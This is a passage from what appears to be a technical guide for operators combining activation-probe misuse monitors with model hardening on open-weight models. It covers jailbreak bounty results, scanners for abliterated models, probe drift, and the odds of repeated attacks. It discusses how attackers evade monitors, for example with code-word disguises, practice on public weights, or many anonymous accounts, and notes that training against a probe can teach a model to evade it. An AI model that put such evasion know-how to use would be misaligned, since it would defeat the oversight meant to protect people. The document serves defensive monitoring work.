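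The second checks account for nearly all of the computation. With an escalated share $r$, the average cost per token is about

$$2Ld + r\cdot 2N$$

For gpt-oss-120b and a 4-billion-parameter classifier with an escalation rate of $r = 5.5\%$, the probe contributes about 0.2 million operations and the classifier 440 million, assuming that escalated exchanges are as long as the others. An operator would therefore save money mainly by escalating fewer exchanges, since a simpler probe would save almost nothing.

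To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to search for universal jailbreaks using adaptive attacks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that obtains detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it obtained answers at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. The table compares four generations of the system and gives the computation each uses relative to the first.

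| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last row represents an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

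The new system uses much less computation, and the evidence for this is convincing. Cunningham and colleagues also claim that it was the most robust system they tested, but attackers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too little data to establish this. If each attempt had been as likely to succeed as on the earlier cascade, attackers would have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the first system's success rate, the chance would be about 12%. The researchers also changed the payments and questions between rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

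The claim about refusals also depends on which system is used for comparison. The 0.05% refusal rate in the abstract is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025, but closer to the 0.073% in the table for the researchers' own version of that system. The two intermediate systems also refused less often than the final one.

A paid contest also misses some attackers. Experts outside the contest used automated tools and a lot of effort to find a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, which no contestant found. An operator should expect outside experts to find one for the newer system too, and has no reason to assume that a determined group would stop at 1,736 hours.

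### What carries over to open-weight models

OpenAI uses activation classifiers to monitor its own models. According to the company's August 2026 description, the classifiers run at every token a model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. The investigators examine the model's tool use and, where available, its reasoning. Earlier monitoring focused on the most advanced models inside the company and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

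This is OpenAI's own description, and it concerns misbehaviour by agents more than misuse by customers. It suggests that the company finds activation checks cheap enough to run continuously, but that doesn't show how many incidents they catch.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all hold data that few operators could collect. Anthropic tested its probe on thousands of recorded attempts to jailbreak earlier systems, and observed the finished system on a month of real traffic. Evidence from open-weight models is thinner. At Barclays, Tatsat and Shater tested their tool-call probes on a public dataset, *AERIC* uses benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues timed DMI-Lib on existing collections of conversations. IBM's plug-in comes with example scripts, including one for a probe that reads the activations just before an agent acts and estimates whether its next step follows an instruction planted in a tool's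 output. An operator would still have to test how well such a probe works on its own agents.

Anthropic's cost savings and training method should transfer fairly well to self-hosted models, because they depend on how transformers work and not on who owns the weights. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe. Language models generated the examples from a written set of rules about what is harmful, and an operator can generate examples the same way. To set thresholds for many of its tests, Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and aimed for a flag rate of 0.1%.

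The robustness result is harder to apply to open-weight models. The attackers in Anthropic's test could only send prompts to a model whose weights they had never seen. Attackers of an open-weight service can first practise on the public weights, using their own probe. To learn how much this helps attackers, an operator would have to give its own testers the public weights.

### Checking a downloaded model for missing safety training

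A monitor's second stage catches some harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, but the operator still needs to know whether the model refuses any at all. Thousands of modified versions of open-weight models circulate on sites such as Hugging Face, and some no longer refuse harmful requests. An operator may download one by mistake or receive altered weights under a trusted name.

Messenger, at Google Cloud, built a scanner that looks for such changes in activations, which he describes in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026). It runs 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction between the average activations of the two groups, projects every prompt onto it and computes

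$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the averages for harmful and harmless prompts and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ measures the spread within the groups. A model passes above 3.5 and receives a critical warning below 2.0. The idea is that safety training pulls the groups apart, and removing it lets them fall back together. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one GPU.

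The table shows five of the 14 models. The fourth column gives the share of 20 harmful requests that each model answered. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from a model's weights.

| Model | Change | Separation | Requests answered | Scan result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 5.67 | 57% | Pass |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Training without refusals | 1.32 | 95% | Critical |
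| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | Standard abliteration | 3.33 | 93% | Warning |
| Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | A variant of abliteration | 4.54 | 100% | Pass |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuning to comply | 5.45 | 97% | Pass |

The scan identified models with no safety training but passed two that answered nearly everything. Messenger tested it on 14 models, each time setting the thresholds on 13 and classifying the one left out, and it was right for 10. One of the four errors was due to a faulty label, because Mistral-7B-Instruct was labelled safety-trained but answered 95% of the harmful requests. The measurements are also noisy. The confidence interval crossed the passing threshold for 62% of them, so a different set of 16 pairs could easily have changed the verdict.

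A second check compares the model's directions with those of a trusted copy. A model fails if the cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger counts the altered Gemma as caught by this check. But at the layer the scanner would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model passes under the stated rule. It fails only at some other layers. DarkIdol passes both checks at every layer.

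If an operator has a trusted copy, comparing cryptographic hashes is a better first test. Hashes are short codes that change if even one bit of the file differs. Comparing activations is more useful after a legitimate conversion, such as compression to lower precision, because the conversion changes the hash. In an earlier test, compressing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to four bits changed its separation by at most 4.4%.

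Asking the model harmful questions is also worthwhile. The 20 questions took two to three minutes per model. All seven models that had been altered or had never received safety training answered at least 75% of them, and six of the seven others answered 57% or less. Messenger correctly notes that someone could train a model to refuse well-known test questions, but operators can write their own questions. Running both tests on a model from an unfamiliar source takes only a few minutes.

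### Keeping the monitor working

A probe stays accurate only if the activations it reads continue to represent the same things. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and compression or an inference engine update can too. A software bug can also make the probe read the wrong layer without raising an error. The operator should keep a fixed set of prompts with known scores and rerun them after every change.

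A practical way to set the threshold for a new probe is to run it in shadow mode first, as Anthropic does, and then choose a threshold that flags no more exchanges than the operator can handle. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with a million exchanges a day would produce 500 alarms a day. If a person spends five minutes on each, that is about 42 hours of work every day.

Those reviews supply labels for the next version of the probe, but only for exchanges that the current one flagged. Random checks of the rest find few of the harmful exchanges it missed. If a service has 100 harmful exchanges in a million and the monitor misses 10 of them, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain, on average, 0.1 of the missed ones. Reviewing exchanges just below the threshold should find more, and so should sending known attacks through the live system to check whether the monitor flags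 them.

Logs should record the score, the threshold, the versions of the model and the probe, and how the operator responded to any alarm. Storing activations is rarely worthwhile. Llama 70B's activations take up about 1.3 GB for an exchange of 1,000 tokens, and the operator can recompute them from the text and the same weights. The text itself may contain medical details, trade secrets or passwords, so the operator needs rules about who may read it, how soon to delete it and whether it may become training data. Any activations the operator keeps should have the same protection, because the model computed them from that text.

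The operator also has to decide in advance what an alarm should trigger. *AERIC* lists four options: stop the reply, ask the user a question, switch to a more cautious way of answering, or send the case to a person. It warns that stopping automatically can leave users with a confusing half-finished answer. For an agent, the software can hold back a tool call until the second check finishes, and a short delay is acceptable if the call would delete files or send money. In a chat, the user sees each word almost as soon as the model produces it. A monitor that exports activations in the background runs slightly behind the model, so an operator that wants to block harmful text has to hold back the latest tokens until their scores arrive.

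## Monitoring and training used together: combined experiments

Adversarial training and unlearning make attempts at misuse less likely to succeed, but they do not show the operator who is trying or how. An activation monitor can detect attempts, including ones the model refuses, and can stop a harmful reply partway through. The operator can also refit a probe on newly labelled attacks within hours, without changing the model's answers. But a monitor does not remove the model's harmful abilities, so if it misses a request, the user gets whatever the model writes.

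### Repeated attempts

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model yields to 10% of jailbreak attempts and the monitor misses 20% of all attempts. If the failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attempts succeed undetected. The chance of at least one undetected success in $n$ attempts is $1-0.98^n$, which passes 50% at 35 attempts, reaches 87% at 100, and approaches 100% as attempts continue.

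The risk is much lower if the first alarm suspends the user. Each attempt then raises an alarm with probability $a = 0.80$, which ends the attack, or succeeds unseen with probability $q = 0.02$. In the remaining 18% of cases the attempt fails unseen and the attacker is back at the start. The chance $P$ of an unseen success before suspension therefore satisfies

$$P = q + (1-q-a)P, \qquad P = \frac{q}{q+a} = \frac{0.02}{0.82} \approx 2.4\%$$

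Assuming independence is optimistic. If every attempt that beats the model also evades the monitor, $q$ rises to 0.10 and the chance becomes 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. That is more than four times the chance under independence, even though the model still fails on 10% of attempts and the monitor still misses 20%.

Correlation also affects which defence is worth improving. If the failures are independent, halving the monitor's miss rate to 10% lowers the risk from 2.4% to 1.1%. If the monitor misses every successful attempt, the same improvement lowers the risk only from 11% to 10%, because most of the additional attempts it catches would have failed anyway. In that case, halving the share of attempts the model yields to would lower the risk to about 6%.

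The calculation assumes that the monitor reacts to requests. A monitor that reacts only to harmful replies, like the watermark of Aremu and colleagues, should not raise an alarm when the model refuses, so an attacker can fail repeatedly without being detected. With the same error rates and independent failures, 8% of attempts end in an alarm and 2% in an unseen success, so the attacker's chance of an unseen success before the first alarm is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. An operator that plans to suspend users therefore has good reason to monitor requests as well as replies.

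Suspension also has to be immediate. If the account stays open until someone reviews the alarm the next morning, the attacker may have time for another hundred attempts.

### Whom the operator can suspend

Suspension works well when the operator knows who each user is. Casper and colleagues list identity checks, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage policies among the things a provider can do when it controls access to a model. A company that serves a model to its own staff controls access and knows who its users are. An employee whose account it closes cannot easily open another, and may also face other penalties at work.

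Protection is much weaker when accounts are anonymous. If each account has a 2.4% chance of an undetected success, an attacker has an even chance of at least one after 28 accounts. At 11%, six accounts are enough. The attempts can also be cheap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models with random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal combination cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

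An attacker can do much of this searching on the public weights and save the accounts for prompts that already work there. If half of these prompts also work on the served model, which is within the range Tan and colleagues found for GCG, and the monitor misses 20% of all the prompts sent, the chance of an undetected success before suspension is again about 11%, even if the two defences fail independently. The miss rate will probably be higher too if the attacker has practised against a similar probe.

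When instructions planted in a web page set off the alarm, the operator should stop the model's action and block the page. Suspending the user is the wrong response, because they may only have asked for a summary of a page that somebody else had tampered with.

False alarms also limit how harsh an automatic response can be. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's system, an employee who sends 50 harmless requests a day would trigger a false alarm about once every 40 working days. A short automatic hold followed by human review stops further attempts without locking out honest users for long.

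### Two defences in the weights

Some of the most detailed published results on combined defences are for two kinds of training used together. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to models trained on data filtered to remove biological-threat material, then attacked the resulting models in several ways.

In the few-shot attack, the prompt contained 16 other questions with their answers. For the activation attack, the researchers optimised a perturbation to make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, and added it at five depths of the network. For the open-book test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the model saw the abstract with each question. The table summarises how well the defences worked.

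| Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering and circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Some resistance, less than circuit breaking alone | Strong resistance |
| GCG suffix | More resistance than circuit breaking alone | About the same |
| Changed activations | Weak on multiple-choice questions | More resistance |
| Fine-tuning on biological-threat text | Resistance up to 10,000 steps | At most slightly better |
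| Abstract with the answer in the prompt | Little resistance | Strong resistance |
| Fine-tuning, then the abstract | None | None |

The open-book result best explains why data filtering and circuit breaking work well together. A model trained on filtered data can still use an answer supplied in its context, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from.

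Users of a service cannot carry out the attack in the last row, but the operator might accidentally weaken the defence in a similar way. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. If an operator applied circuit breaking, then fine-tuned the model on company documents and connected a search tool, the model could end up as capable of using information from hazardous papers as it was before circuit breaking.

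These experiments tested knowledge with exam questions and did not include a monitor. They are good evidence that two defences can protect against different attacks, but provide little evidence of how often a monitor would catch attacks that get past both.

### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic studied the use of two detectors on one model. They scored recorded jailbreak attempts with a linear probe and two text classifiers of different sizes, then computed the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of detectors. This correlation is 1 when both detectors rank the attempts in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The probe agreed less with the larger text classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other, which the researchers take as evidence that the probe's errors are more independent.

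Weighted averages of two detectors' scores performed as expected. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's let through far fewer attacks than either detector did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain, even though it required running a second language model.

The researchers chose the weights separately for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which makes every combination look better than it is. The effect is probably small for the probe pair, since equal weights did almost as well. A bigger problem is that the smaller text classifier was also weaker than the probe, so part of the difference between the pairs may come from the probe being a better detector rather than from the correlation of its errors. Two detectors can also have a low rank correlation over all attempts and still miss the same attacks, because the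 few attacks that both score low hardly affect the correlation.

An operator that has the resources for a second check should still prefer a text classifier to a second probe on the same activations. The classifier has its own weights, so it may correctly classify a passage that the served model processes incorrectly.

### The missing experiment

Experiments that harden a model, fit an activation monitor to it and attack the two together appear to be rare. Anthropic's paid attackers faced Claude's safety training as well as the monitor, but Cunningham and colleagues did not vary that training to measure its contribution. They cite earlier work at Anthropic that found the classifiers were the main factor in how well such a system resists attack. They also list training models to resist disguised requests as future work. Timm and colleagues recommend layered defences, including activation monitors,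 based on tests of each company's product as a whole. Those tests can show that one product is safer than another, but not how much each layer contributes.

A model's failures and its monitor's are probably partly independent and partly correlated. A probe that reads the separate harmfulness signal found by Zhao and colleagues should catch some jailbreaks even when the model complies. But an activation monitor depends on the model's understanding of the text. If an attacker describes a chemical in code words and the model doesn't recognise the request as dangerous, the model will have no reason to refuse and the probe may have nothing to detect. Unusually clever disguises are therefore the most likely cause of joint failures, and operators would benefit from including many of them in their tests.

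### Refitting the probe after training

Hardening can also damage the monitor directly, because a probe learns where one set of weights represents harmful content. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, froze them, and measured how much accuracy they kept after compressing or fine-tuning the models. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Across six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

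Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Change to the model | Comparisons | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to lower precision | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a compressed model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

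Probes for personal data showed large drops in 57% of comparisons, and probes for harmful requests did in 36%. The harmfulness probes degraded mainly after fine-tuning on refusals and safety, the kind of training an operator would use to harden its model. They were much more stable after the model was fine-tuned to remove personal data from text.

A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger loss of recall at the thresholds operators use. Over all updates, the harmfulness probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. The recall figure is fairly rough because each test contained at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% rate allowed only one or two false positives. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to replies and by 0.030 for those applied to prompts, which is a concern for monitors that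 score the model's output as it is generated.

Other studies also found that fine-tuning matters more than compression, but their results differ on which probes are safe. Duan's most stable probe separated dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous in the public XSTest set. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest and Qwen2.5-7B, and reports a fall of 8.1 points after refusal training on just 256 examples. Longer training can do more harm. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes kept working on models distilled from the ones they were trained on. An operator can't tell in advance whether a probe will keep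 working after further training, so it has to measure the probe's performance again.

In most cases the signal has moved rather than disappeared. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that takes the new activations $h'$ back to where the old ones were. The old probe then scores

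$$s = w\cdot A h' + b$$

This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, under a lenient rule that counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the loss or reached an AUROC above 0.70. Recoveries usually exceeded what the rule required. Harmfulness probes returned to an AUROC of 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update.

The repair may work less well after circuit breaking or RMU, though Duan did not test it with either method. Both mainly change the activations on harmful text. Activations on ordinary prompts would barely change, so a map fitted to them would correct almost nothing. After this kind of training, an operator should fit a new probe on labelled examples.

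The probe needs a new threshold after training even if it still ranks exchanges perfectly. If training raises every score by 2, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold will flag many more harmless exchanges. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer (2026) set the threshold of an internal monitor on a 135-million-parameter model so that 5% of 250 harmless prompts raised an alarm. After a round of defensive training, the threshold that gave the same rate had risen from 1.27 to 4.78.

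The example probably exaggerates the shift most operators would see, because the defensive training was designed to raise this monitor's readings and the model is tiny. The paper elsewhere gives 4.63 as the threshold for what seems to be the same model before the training, so some of the apparent shift may come from differences between calibration runs. Rechecking a threshold takes only a set of harmless prompts and a few minutes, so operators have little reason to skip it.

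### What unlearning leaves to detect

Unlearning could remove the signal the monitor needs along with the knowledge, but the evidence so far suggests that most methods don't. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attached a new output layer to each internal layer of unlearned models, trained these output layers on some of the supposedly forgotten questions, and tested them on the rest. On three benchmarks, including WMDP, the models mostly still held the information internally and had only stopped expressing it. Jang and colleagues found an exception in RMU, where their probes recovered no useful trace of the answers.

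Both experiments looked for answers, but a misuse monitor only needs to recognise what a request is about. A model that has unlearned how to modify a virus can still represent a request as being about modifying viruses. RMU may even make hazardous subjects easier to detect, because a newly fitted probe could learn to detect RMU's fixed target direction, much as a watermark monitor detects its secret direction. This needs testing before anyone relies on it, since RMU also affects some harmless biology topics, which the probe might flag too.

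If data filtering removes almost all text about a subject from a model's training data, the model may have only a crude representation of that subject and might not distinguish a dangerous request from a routine one in the same field. A separate text classifier trained on the subject is probably the safer monitor for such a model.

Unlearning also changes how a model replies to harmful requests. A model treated with circuit breaking may answer a weapons question with nonsense, which a probe trained on fluent harmful answers may not flag. The reply is harmless, but the operator gets no warning that someone is trying to obtain harmful information. The probe's training examples should therefore include replies written by the final model, with separate labels for the user's intention and the content of the reply.

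### An order of work

These dependencies mean that an operator should do the work in a particular order:

1. Choose the model. The operator cannot add data filtering later, and every later step depends on these weights.
2. Finish fine-tuning for the service's own purpose, then unlearn and harden. Each of these steps can undo the others, so measure refusals and hazardous knowledge again at the end. Combining steps may help. O'Brien and colleagues ran latent adversarial attacks during circuit breaking and found the result about as good as circuit breaking overall, and better against some prompt attacks.
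3. Compress the model if the service will use a compressed version. Then fit the probe and set its threshold on the exact weights that users will reach.
4. Attack the model and the monitor together.
5. Use confirmed alarms to improve both, and repeat the later steps whenever the weights change.

In the joint test, the operator should record whether the model gave a harmful answer and whether the monitor raised an alarm on every attempt. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed and 200 escape the monitor. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 20 attempts would both succeed and escape the monitor. If the count is closer to 100, the monitor is missing most of the successful attacks, even though its overall miss rate is still 20%.

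This test gets harder as the model improves. With 20 misses among 100 successes, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. If hardening cuts the success rate to 1%, testers need about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 successes. An operator can get more examples by writing the start of a harmful reply and letting the hardened model continue it, but these may not resemble what a real jailbreak produces. The testers should also have the public weights and a probe trained on them.

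Confirmed alarms are useful training data, but training only on attacks that the monitor caught can make the two defences fail together. In the original illustration, 10% of attempts succeed against the model, and the monitor catches four fifths of those. Suppose the operator trains the model on the caught attacks and it then resists all such attacks. Only 2% of attempts now succeed, but the monitor misses all of them, so the share that succeed undetected is still 2%.

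Real training would probably generalise to some of the missed attacks, so the outcome should be better than this. Training also prevents harm if the monitor only reports attacks and doesn't block them. But the operator needs another way to find the attacks the monitor misses, such as using its own testers or checking exchanges that scored just below the threshold, and should give those attacks priority in the next round of hardening.

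The operator should train the model on attack prompts paired with the desired replies, rather than on the monitor's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model to lower a fixed probe's score can teach it to evade that probe while continuing to give harmful answers, although newly fitted probes still worked.

The monitor and the model can be updated on different schedules. The operator can add yesterday's attacks to the probe's training data and deploy the new probe after a quick check for false alarms. Hardening the model changes its answers and makes the current probe unreliable, so it is better to collect attacks for a larger round of training. In both cases the operator should keep some confirmed attacks out of training, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the defences generalise beyond the prompts used in training.
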